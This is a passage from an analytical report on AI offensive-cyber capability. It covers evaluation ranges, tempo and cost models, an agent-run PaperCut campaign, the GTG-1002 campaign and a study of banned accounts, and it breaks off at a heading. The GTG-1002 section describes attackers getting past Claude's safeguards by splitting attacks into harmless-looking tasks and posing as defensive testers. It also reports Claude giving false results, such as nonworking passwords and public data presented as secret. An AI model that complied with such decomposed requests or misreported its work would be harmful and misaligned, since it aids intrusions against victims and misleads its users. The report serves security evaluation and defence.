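In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Since the three successful runs completed all 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18.

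That is later than a constant risk of failure would predict. A model that finishes 30% of the time and faces the same risk at every step would get through only about 12 steps in its failed runs. Mythos Preview seems to have passed the early steps quite reliably and then met a few that were much harder, though with only ten runs this could be chance.

Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in parts of the range that contain ordinary IT systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. When evaluators test a long chain only from beginning to end, they learn little about a model's ability at the steps after the one where it stops. They can learn more by also starting some runs partway through.

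A newer version of Mythos Preview did considerably better. AISI reported in May that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten. By then, GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's earlier *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten and did not finish Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 completed an average of about 22 steps on The Last Ones, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

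These results depended on large token budgets. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. That is twelve times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they studied on this range were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it couldn't get any further, and the newer Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

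### Do puzzle scores predict range results?

Researchers can check whether chaining and autonomy vary independently of peak skill by comparing the same models' results on narrow tasks and on The Last Ones.

AISI has published scores of both kinds for several leading models. It also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models from Chinese developers that anyone can download and run, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested a third Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

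| Model | Narrow tests | Average steps on The Last Ones | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% on expert-level tasks | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 69% on expert-level tasks | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% on expert-level tasks | 16 or fewer | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to GLM-5.2 on 70 mixed tasks | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% on ExploitBench | 17 | 1 of 10 |
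| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 on 70 mixed tasks; 24% on ExploitBench | 11 | 0 of 10 |

Scores on narrow tests predict the broad order of models on the range fairly well. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were well ahead of GPT-5.4 on expert-level tasks and also got further through the range. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones.

Small differences in the table mean very little. Digital Watch gives Mythos Preview 68.6% on expert-level tasks, while AISI's April report gives it 73%, so GPT-5.5's lead on those tasks may not be real. The number of finished attempts is even less precise. If a model finishes three attempts out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If it finishes none of the ten, the interval still reaches 31%.

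The same problem affects the comparison between GPT-5.5, with three finishes, and the newer Mythos Preview, with six. If both models had a 45% chance of finishing, their totals over ten runs each would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps is more informative, because a run that stops at step 25 counts for more than one that stops at step 5.

#### Two models that did worse on the range

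GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, shows the clearest mismatch between performance on narrow tasks and on long operations. On AISI's narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell further, matching Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but doing worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

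AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because one step was too hard or because it could no longer manage a long operation. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same pattern for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It rates the model's technical depth on self-contained tasks as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GLM-5.2 solved none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, while the other three did better. GLM-5.2 often completed the first stage of an attack and then failed to build on it. Irregular attributes the gap mainly to sustained execution, since the model's individual techniques were sophisticated enough.

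Two independent groups therefore found a model whose narrow scores were a misleading guide to its ability to carry out a whole attack. The error was modest. AISI puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the leading closed models on narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on the range, so an evaluator who used only the narrow tasks would have underestimated the gap by about three months.

The narrow tests made GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro look more dangerous than they were on the range. That supports the claim that chaining can vary separately from peak skill, but not the worry that peak-skill tests miss harm.

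#### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a better example of that worry. On the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 took over the simulated company network in one of ten attempts and completed an average of 17 steps. An evaluator who tested only whether it could write a full browser exploit might have considered it harmless.

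The two results are compatible because a model can complete The Last Ones with more ordinary techniques than a browser exploit. Kimi K3 was still skilled, earning partial credit on ExploitBench and scoring higher than GLM-5.2. But it remained well behind the leading American models, which averaged 28.5 steps on the range. The best two completed the range in six and seven of their ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The result is therefore much better evidence that tests of exploit skill can't rule out whole attacks than it is for any particular estimate of the threat from Kimi K3.

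Other data suggest that peak skill and reliability often rise together. McFadyen and colleagues analysed ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and found that newer ones solved harder tasks and also succeeded more consistently at the tasks they could solve. A small gain in reliability has a large effect over 32 steps, so range results could improve suddenly even if only the model's skill at single steps had changed. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test.

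### Changing the scaffold while the model stays the same

Comparisons between models can't separate the effect of integration from the effect of the model. A more direct test keeps the model fixed and changes the scaffold.

McFadyen and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of this kind, although the part that varied the feedback did not include hacking. They gave six models the same basic scaffold, which allowed repeated submissions, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct. In the other, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

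On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically significant benefit on the other three benchmarks. Increasing budgets beyond the usual published limits added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and on the mathematics benchmark, but less than half a point on SWE-Bench Pro.

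A scaffold can therefore change a model's score substantially, but the amount depends on the task. Some of the feedback in AISI's experiment resembles what an attacker would get anyway, such as whether a stolen password opens an account. But the experiment's feedback was always correct, while a real network may give ambiguous or deliberately false signals. The success of one step also doesn't show whether the model is on the right path to its goal.

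AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three ways of using models to look for weaknesses in a real system. Over two weeks, AISI staff tried them on a test copy of their own research platform, assuming the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. In the first set-up, a commercial coding agent only read the source code. In the second, an autonomous agent explored the running system. In the third, a security researcher worked with a model, approved each action and followed up promising leads by hand.

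The agent that read the code reported the most problems, but many were minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. This set-up took the least effort to start but needed the most human time. The other two set-ups uncovered a serious weakness the staff had not known about. Exploiting it took five chained steps, after which an ordinary user could reach other people's data.

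Access to the live system seems to have mattered more than autonomy in this case. The autonomous agent and the supervised model both found the weakness, so the chain did not depend on removing the human. The comparison is informal, though. AISI used several models, human effort varied between set-ups, and the exercise covered a single platform, so the results can't be used to estimate how much integration adds for a given model.

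One run can also build on the work of another. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several short attempts, each starting from the beginning, helped least on tasks where a model has to build on earlier changes to its environment. In an attack on a real network, some of the work from earlier attempts may remain. RAND observed one AI model using access that a different model had already gained, which saved it time and money. Two models that could not complete an operation separately might therefore complete it by working one after the other, and a test that resets the network after each attempt would not detect this.

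## Speed, volume and cost: how harm can grow with no gain in skill

AISI's ranges measure how far a model gets through an attack on a simulated network where nobody tries to stop it. On a real network, the same steps can succeed or fail depending on how long they take. An attacker will also find more victims if they can afford to run those steps a thousand times instead of once.

Tempo is how fast an operation moves from start to objective, compared with how fast defenders can respond. A five-hour attack has a high tempo against a company whose staff read security alerts the next morning, but a low one against a company that cuts off suspicious machines within minutes. Throughput is how many operations an attacker can run in a given time with a fixed amount of money and people. It can be high even when tempo is low, as when a thousand agents each take a month to get through a network. A team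 that takes over one bank in ten minutes and then spends a year planning the next attack has high tempo but low throughput. Cost per attempt can vary independently of both, since an attacker may pay extra for speed.

Speed, volume and cost can all change while a model's peak skill stays the same. If a developer halves the price of a model or runs it on faster chips, the model's score on an exploit benchmark doesn't change.

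### Illustration 1: a race with the defender

Suppose an attack takes A hours on average, and the defender takes D hours on average to notice and stop it, with both clocks starting when the attacker gets in. Suppose also that both times are random with constant rates, so that each side's chance of finishing in the next minute is the same however long it has already been working. The attacker's chance of finishing first is then:

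D / (A + D)

If the response takes 24 hours on average and the attack takes 48, the attacker wins 24/72 of the time, or about 33%. If AI cuts the average attack to 5 hours, the attacker wins 24/29 of the time, or about 83%. To bring that back to 33%, the defender would have to respond in an average of two and a half hours.

| Average response | Attacker's chance with a 48-hour attack | Attacker's chance with a 5-hour attack |
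|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 17% |
| 24 hours | 33% | 83% |
| 14 days | 88% | 99% |

Extra speed adds most when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. A defender who needs two weeks was probably going to lose anyway.

The constant rates are unrealistic because they let a few attacks finish within minutes even when the average is 48 hours. If the slow attack instead always takes exactly 48 hours and the fast one exactly 5, and only the response time is random, the attacker's chance of finishing before the response rises from 14% to 81%. That increase is even larger than the one with constant rates, so the main result doesn't depend on that assumption.

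### Illustration 2: whether a target is worth attacking

An attack is profitable on average when the probability of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost. A 5% chance of gaining £20,000 is worth £1,000, so an attacker would lose £1,000 on average if the attempt cost £2,000, but gain £935 if it cost £65. With the chance of success still at 5%, that lower cost reduces the smallest sum worth pursuing from £40,000 to £1,300, which makes far more people and small businesses worth attacking.

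A price of £65 is plausible for computing alone, since AISI's most expensive single attempt at a hacking task cost $60. Attackers also have to pay for servers, stolen accounts and their own time, and they risk prison. If those add £1,000 to each attempt, the total comes to £1,065 and the target is no longer worth attacking.

### Illustration 3: volume

If an attack works 1% of the time, trying it once on each of 10,000 targets produces an average of 100 victims. At £65 an attempt, the campaign costs £650,000. At £2,000 an attempt, the same budget pays for 325 attempts, which produce an average of about three victims.

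An evaluator who watched this model make ten attempts would most likely see ten failures. The total may also be far from the average of 100 victims if the attempts have much in common. If they are independent, the total will almost always be between 70 and 130, but if they all exploit the same flaw, one software update or one filter at a large hosting company could stop most of them.

### Tempo and throughput in the PaperCut campaign

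GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, recorded the timing of a campaign against PaperCut, print-management software that many schools use. PaperCut's maker published a warning about flaws in the software on 27 August 2026. Four days later, an attacker began work using a DeepSeek model running inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

The attacker took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to a first break-in, and had full control of that victim's network about two hours later. Hundreds of agents launched the main campaign the next morning. By the following afternoon, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

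At one point the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. That burst overstates their overall speed. At the same rate they would have reached about 1,500 organisations in an hour, but they reached 78 in the first hour. When the attacker went on to take full control of a network, doing so took between 5 and 144 minutes.

### The scarcity of skilled attackers

Most organisations have never had to withstand an expert intruder, because there are few such people and they have better targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this attacker scarcity. In Irregular's example, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of a targeted, expert-level intrusion because of this scarcity, not because it has good defences. Large companies benefit too, because so few groups can sustain an operation against a hardened network that defenders can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

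Irregular argues that AI removes this protection by making the expert's part of the work cheap. Attackers can then target small organisations, much as in the second illustration, and probe more of a large organisation's systems at once. The burden also falls unevenly, because an attacker can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders have to review every change and sort through every alert, including those triggered by failed attacks.

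*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that small organisations were always exposed to mass attacks, such as a virus sent to a million addresses, but were safe from attackers who would study their network and work through it by hand. A skilled person's time cost more than such an attack could earn from a small victim. On this account, AI lets attackers give individual attention to victims they used to attack indiscriminately. The PaperCut campaign fits this account, because its agents took over a US high school's network in seven minutes, and few human experts would have found that target worth their time.

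Irregular's evidence comes mainly from its own evaluations, including an expert-level cryptography task, rather than from counts of attacks on small firms. Its argument also involves a gain in skill, since expertise becomes less scarce because models can now do things that only experts could do before. A test of peak skill would detect that gain, but it would not measure how many targets an attacker can afford to attack once a model has the skill.

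### How quickly attackers strike and defenders repair

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further (*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*). Data from 2026 support this for the fastest attacks, but less strongly for the typical flaw.

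#### From disclosure to exploitation

Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public demonstration code within 48 hours, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes of the code's publication. The 91% presumably covers only flaws that attackers used at all, since attackers ignore the great majority of published flaws. Attackers can even start before a flaw is disclosed. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public fix.

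Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher (*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026, cited in Greig, 2026). Google's researchers attribute the increase to the rapid use of serious flaws rather than to a flood of new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse a published fix than to discover a new flaw. After a flaw in BeyondTrust's software was disclosed, one group was exploiting it within four days and five more within seven.

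Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found much less acceleration in a larger set of 495 flaws. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in each of the two previous years. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Yet the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. These results are compatible if attackers are exploiting older flaws sooner than before while the number of very fast attacks holds steady. Google's count covers July and August, which VulnCheck's does not, and the two companies track different sets of flaws, so neither count refutes the other.

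Ezra and Zhang report a third series, from the incident-response company Mandiant, in which the average time from disclosure to attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. By 2025, attacks came an average of seven days *before* disclosure. This series is the most dramatic and the easiest to misread. The average can be negative because it includes zero-days, and a few that attackers used in secret for months can pull it down a long way. It also turned negative before AI agents were in use, as Ezra and Zhang point out, and professional groups had already learned by then to attack before a fix was available.

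#### From first access to spread

CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. For criminal groups, the average was 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 the year before, and the fastest case took 27 seconds.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes an even steeper fall in the time intruders take to hand their access to another criminal group. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, and the group that receives their access may steal data or demand a ransom. The median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

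The hand-off became shorter mainly because the groups stopped advertising access on underground markets and began working together directly, not because of AI. The first group now installs the second group's software during the break-in. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The case is still relevant because better coordination made these attacks far faster without requiring harder hacking. It also shows that a faster attack is not, by itself, evidence that the attacker used AI.

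Defenders did not speed up to match. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11. That rise came largely from spies and from North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities, two groups with a median of 122 days. They were trying to stay hidden as long as possible, so speed is a poor measure of the danger they pose.

#### From disclosure to repair

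Verizon's 2026 annual report on data breaches, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, found that software flaws were attackers' most common way in, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*). The median time to repair a flaw on the US government's list of those known to be exploited rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11 (IT Brew's *By the numbers*).

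The share of these flaws that organisations fully repaired fell from 38% to 26%, according to CISO Platform, a community site for security managers. At those rates, the median organisation would have repaired about four flaws in each year. Multiplying a median by an overall share is only a rough check, but it suggests that repair capacity stayed flat while the work grew by almost half. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, reaches a similar view. Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied more than a billion repair records for the study, concludes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

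The workload has since grown. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, Greig reports. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse had earlier warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends repairing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Even in well-run organisations, 60% to 70% of known exploited flaws are still open after seven days. An attacker who starts four days after a warning, as the one behind the PaperCut campaign did, can therefore expect most systems to be unrepaired. Starting after four hours instead would gain that attacker some extra victims, but slow repairs already leave most of the victims exposed at four days.

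### Whether fast attacks give themselves away

Fast, automated activity tends to be noisy. An agent that tries hundreds of passwords or scans a whole network in a minute leaves traces that a patient human would avoid. If the noise makes defenders respond sooner, it can cancel the benefit of speed. In the race above, a five-hour attack that sets off enough alarms to cut the average response time from 24 hours to 2.5 hours is no more likely to succeed than the silent 48-hour attack.

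Agents also make careless mistakes. Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned how one autonomous attack worked because the agent started a file server in its own home directory and exposed the attacker's tools and session logs. In the PaperCut campaign, the agents attacked organisations in some of the 28 countries the attacker had told them to avoid. GreyNoise, which had been tracking the attacker's main server since July, helped warn victims around the clock.

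But an alarm helps only if someone acts on it in time. Mandiant found that security teams often treat the signs of a first break-in as a minor infection, though a ransomware group may be inside the system 22 seconds later. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves. In the rest, an outsider or the attacker told them. Enough noise can even help attackers, because analysts who face thousands of alerts may miss the one that matters. This objection is therefore strongest for well-staffed targets, and much weaker for the schools and small firms that have become viable targets because attacks are cheap.

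### Whether defenders can automate too

AI can also speed up defence. AISI and the NCSC have described how it could help strengthen systems and detect threats (AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*). Microsoft, which sells security products, argues that the abilities that help attackers can also shift the advantage towards defenders. If attackers and defenders both became ten times faster, the odds in the race would not change.

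David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers and defenders can't use AI equally freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the reasoning. An exploit either works or doesn't, so an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, and automated systems do well with clear signals. Defensive work often has no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder.

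Mistakes are also usually more serious for defenders than for attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender acts on the live systems that the organisation depends on, so a bad update or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

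The race model shows how much that person's time can matter. Suppose an intruder takes 29 minutes on average to spread to another machine. If the defence is instant except for a human approval that takes an hour on average, the intruder spreads first about 67% of the time. If software can isolate the machine within an average of one minute, this falls to about 3%. But if the software reviews 10,000 suspicious events a day and wrongly acts on one in a thousand, it will cut off ten legitimate users or servers a day, which could include a server that runs a hospital's pharmacy.

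Chismon's argument is strongest for actions that are hard to undo. He proposes that defenders judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and isolating one employee's laptop for ten minutes does well on most of these. The argument also applies less to work done before software is in use. A developer's AI can attack a test copy of a program and get the same clear signal as a criminal's AI, without breaking anything people rely on. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects such checks to make new code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous transition in which attackers can use AI against software already in service.

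Garrity gives some early evidence for the more hopeful view. In his data, which run to June 2026, attackers were known to have exploited only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, about the same share as for all flaws. He concludes that wider access to advanced models is, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. In late September, Martin reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June and that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared, though Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow.

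The NCSC is building an automated defence called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that it envisages some agents looking for weaknesses and others defending against them, and that these may not need human intervention. Chismon acknowledges that the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still unsolved. He therefore disagrees with the optimists mostly about timing. They may be right about software written in 2030, but a school with an old print server needs protection now, and it depends on someone having time to install the fixes.

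### Whether attackers can use all the access they gain

An operation with several stages can go no faster than its slowest stage. If a gang can negotiate only ten ransoms a month, breaking into a thousand networks instead of a hundred won't bring in more money. Someone also has to sort the stolen data, find a buyer or launder the proceeds, and banks and police can obstruct each of these steps.

The PaperCut campaign shows signs of such a limit. The attacker gained full control at only 12 of the 395 organisations, or 3%. GreyNoise saw delays of several days between the break-in and full control at some victims, which it attributes to the attacker's failure to follow up. The agents may have broken into more organisations than the attacker was ready to exploit. The 12 cases are therefore a poor measure of what the agents could have done, nor is the number of break-ins a good measure of the harm.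 GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to others.

A gang that breaks into more networks than it can extort can pass the access on to other gangs. In 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise, often one made by another group. A single gang's capacity to extort victims therefore doesn't limit the harm from its break-ins, although the combined capacity of all gangs might. Ezra and Zhang argue that AI is cutting the cost of every stage, including getting paid, but the exploit is the only stage they can measure over 23 years.

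A shortage of negotiators or money launderers limits only attackers who want money. Attackers who want to cause disruption don't need either. Even when an intruder earns nothing, the victim can lose days of work and have to pay for a full investigation. In 2017, the WannaCry attack spread using a leaked exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier, and it disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. Later that year, NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

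## What recorded attacks show about skill and orchestration

WannaCry and NotPetya spread without AI, so large-scale harm alone does not show that AI has changed anything. To test the premises that much harm requires little peak skill and that recent attacks differ in chaining, autonomy and speed, we need cases in which investigators could see what the AI did. The most detailed of these is an espionage campaign from 2025.

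### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to carry out cyberattacks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group organised the work.

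The attackers built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and passed them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. The framework recorded each attack's progress, so the agents could work on several targets at once and continue from earlier sessions.

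#### How much the AI did

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation's tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords to reach further into a network, and made the final decision about which data to take.

| Part of the operation | Claude's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
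| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the short times go together and the long times go together, the operator supplied only 3% to 5% of the working time. Anthropic puts the human share of total effort higher, at 10% to 20%. Neither figure measures decision-making. A person made each of the main decisions to escalate, so the group had automated carrying out its attacks much more thoroughly than directing them.

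At its peak, the campaign produced thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. Anthropic treats this speed as proof that Claude was acting autonomously and not just advising someone. The rate rules out a person typing each command, but an ordinary script can send requests just as fast. The tasks Claude performed are better evidence of autonomy. It mapped networks, worked out which passwords opened which systems, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. By contrast, in a case Anthropic had identified in June 2025, people directed the intrusions throughout.

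#### How much skill the campaign needed

The group relied mostly on free, widely available tools such as network scanners and password crackers. It wrote code mainly to connect those tools to Claude. MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, consists mostly of standard techniques, including scanning for flaws, listing user accounts and logging in with stolen passwords.

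The campaign is evidence that attackers can manage without the rarest skills, but Claude still needed some technical ability. In one of Anthropic's examples, it found a flaw in a target's internet-facing system, researched ways to exploit it and wrote a custom exploit. The flaw was of a well-known kind, and exploiting it is much easier than breaking into a hardened browser. However, a model that couldn't have exploited it would have needed another way into the system.

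Claude also made mistakes that limited its usefulness. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. An operator who has ten minutes to review four hours of work can't check much. Anthropic calls such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A test that counts the best of several attempts would largely hide this unreliability.

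Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the success rate was between 10% and 20%. Nobody has published a comparable rate for a similar campaign run by people, so this rate doesn't show that AI made the attacks more likely to succeed. The campaign is better evidence that AI reduced the labour they required, because a few operators could attack many organisations in parallel.

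#### Reasons to doubt the account

Outsiders can't check most of these figures. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could use to look for the same attackers. It said only that it estimated the 80% to 90% by analyzing tempo, request volumes and activity patterns. It could see what the attackers did with Claude, but not what they did with other tools or by hand, so it may have overestimated the AI's share of the campaign.

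Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, which makes its model look powerful and its security team look vigilant. MITRE's entry adds little independent support because it draws on Anthropic's account. The entry is slightly less definite about who was responsible, describing the group as having a "likely China nexus".

These doubts weaken the claim about autonomy more than the claim about skill, because the autonomy claim depends on an estimate no outsider can reproduce. The claim about skill requires only that a state-backed group with ordinary tools got into a few organisations, which would be unremarkable even without AI.

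### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

A single campaign can't show whether orchestration usually matters more than skill. Guru and colleagues looked for patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observations of the account holders' activity to techniques in MITRE's catalogue and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

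The score adds the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them because they wanted to notice cases such as someone who had built working malware but had no known victims. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed or how much damage it has done.

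#### The weak link with technical skill

The score originally included the person's technical sophistication, so Guru and colleagues removed that part before correlating sophistication with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The number of techniques a person used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 8% for sophistication and 7% for the number of techniques.

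The study measured the skill of the people using the model, while dangerous capability evaluations measure the skill of the model itself. The weak correlation between human skill and risk is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that skill is a poor guide to danger. All 832 accounts used Claude. If Claude supplied the expertise that unskilled users lacked, human skill would stop predicting risk because the model's skill had replaced it. The correlation is thus compatible with the model's skill being very important.

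The way Anthropic chose the accounts could also have weakened the correlation. It included only accounts it had detected, banned and understood well enough to classify. Suppose half of all misusers are skilled, half are high-risk, and the two traits are unrelated. If investigators examine everyone except those who are both unskilled and low-risk, every unskilled person in their sample will be high-risk, but only half of the skilled people will be. The investigators would wrongly conclude that skill made people less dangerous. Anthropic's selection was surely less extreme, but it could have hidden part of a real relationship.

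Measurement error also lowers the observed correlation between skill and risk, since it is hard to judge someone's expertise from their conversations with a chatbot. If random error accounted for 30% of the variation in each measure, an observed correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of 0.40, which would still make skill a limited guide to risk.

#### What set the high-risk accounts apart

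The best single predictor of a high score was using Claude for lateral movement, a kind of hands-on work inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 people did this, and they were more dangerous, with an average score of 56.4 compared with 46.8 for everyone. Most people used Claude earlier in an attack. For instance, 69% used it to develop tools such as malware.

This pattern supports a link between risk and the later stages of an attack. But the pattern may be partly built into the score, because Guru and colleagues also assign risk scores to individual techniques, and lateral movement ranks among the most serious. And someone could ask Claude for help with lateral movement and do everything else by hand, so using Claude for a late stage doesn't mean it linked all the stages together.

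GTG-1002 is Guru and colleagues' main evidence that orchestration matters. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The median was 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number to GTG-1002, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because it used an AI agent to chain ordinary techniques together.

That explanation fits the case well, but the study couldn't test it on the other accounts. MITRE's catalogue has no category for an AI that runs a whole attack or changes course without asking a person, so the data contain no measure of orchestration to correlate with risk. The conclusion comes from one campaign, which Anthropic had already described as unusual.

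About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, an agentic coding tool, but the risk scores for different ways of using Claude, including an ordinary chat window, were statistically indistinguishable. This is evidence against the simple claim that integration is enough to make someone dangerous. The most likely explanation is that having an agent is different from using it to orchestrate an attack. A person can use Claude Code just to write a short script, while GTG-1002 used it to run large parts of an operation.

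#### The rise in medium- and high-risk accounts

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. With so many accounts, chance is an unlikely explanation. The typical score may have risen less than the percentages suggest, because many scores seem to have been close to the boundary between low and medium. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would produce the whole rise.

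The median number of techniques stayed at 16, so people were not attempting a wider range of things, but they were using Claude more during live operations. Its use to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and its use for automated data theft by 6.2%, while its use to build attack tools fell by 12%. This is modest evidence that the use of AI in attacks is moving towards whole operations.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic's models also improved during the study, and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out in the last two months. The same users could have got further in an attack because the model had become more skilled, more reliable over many steps, or both. The study did not use a fixed model, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

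### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

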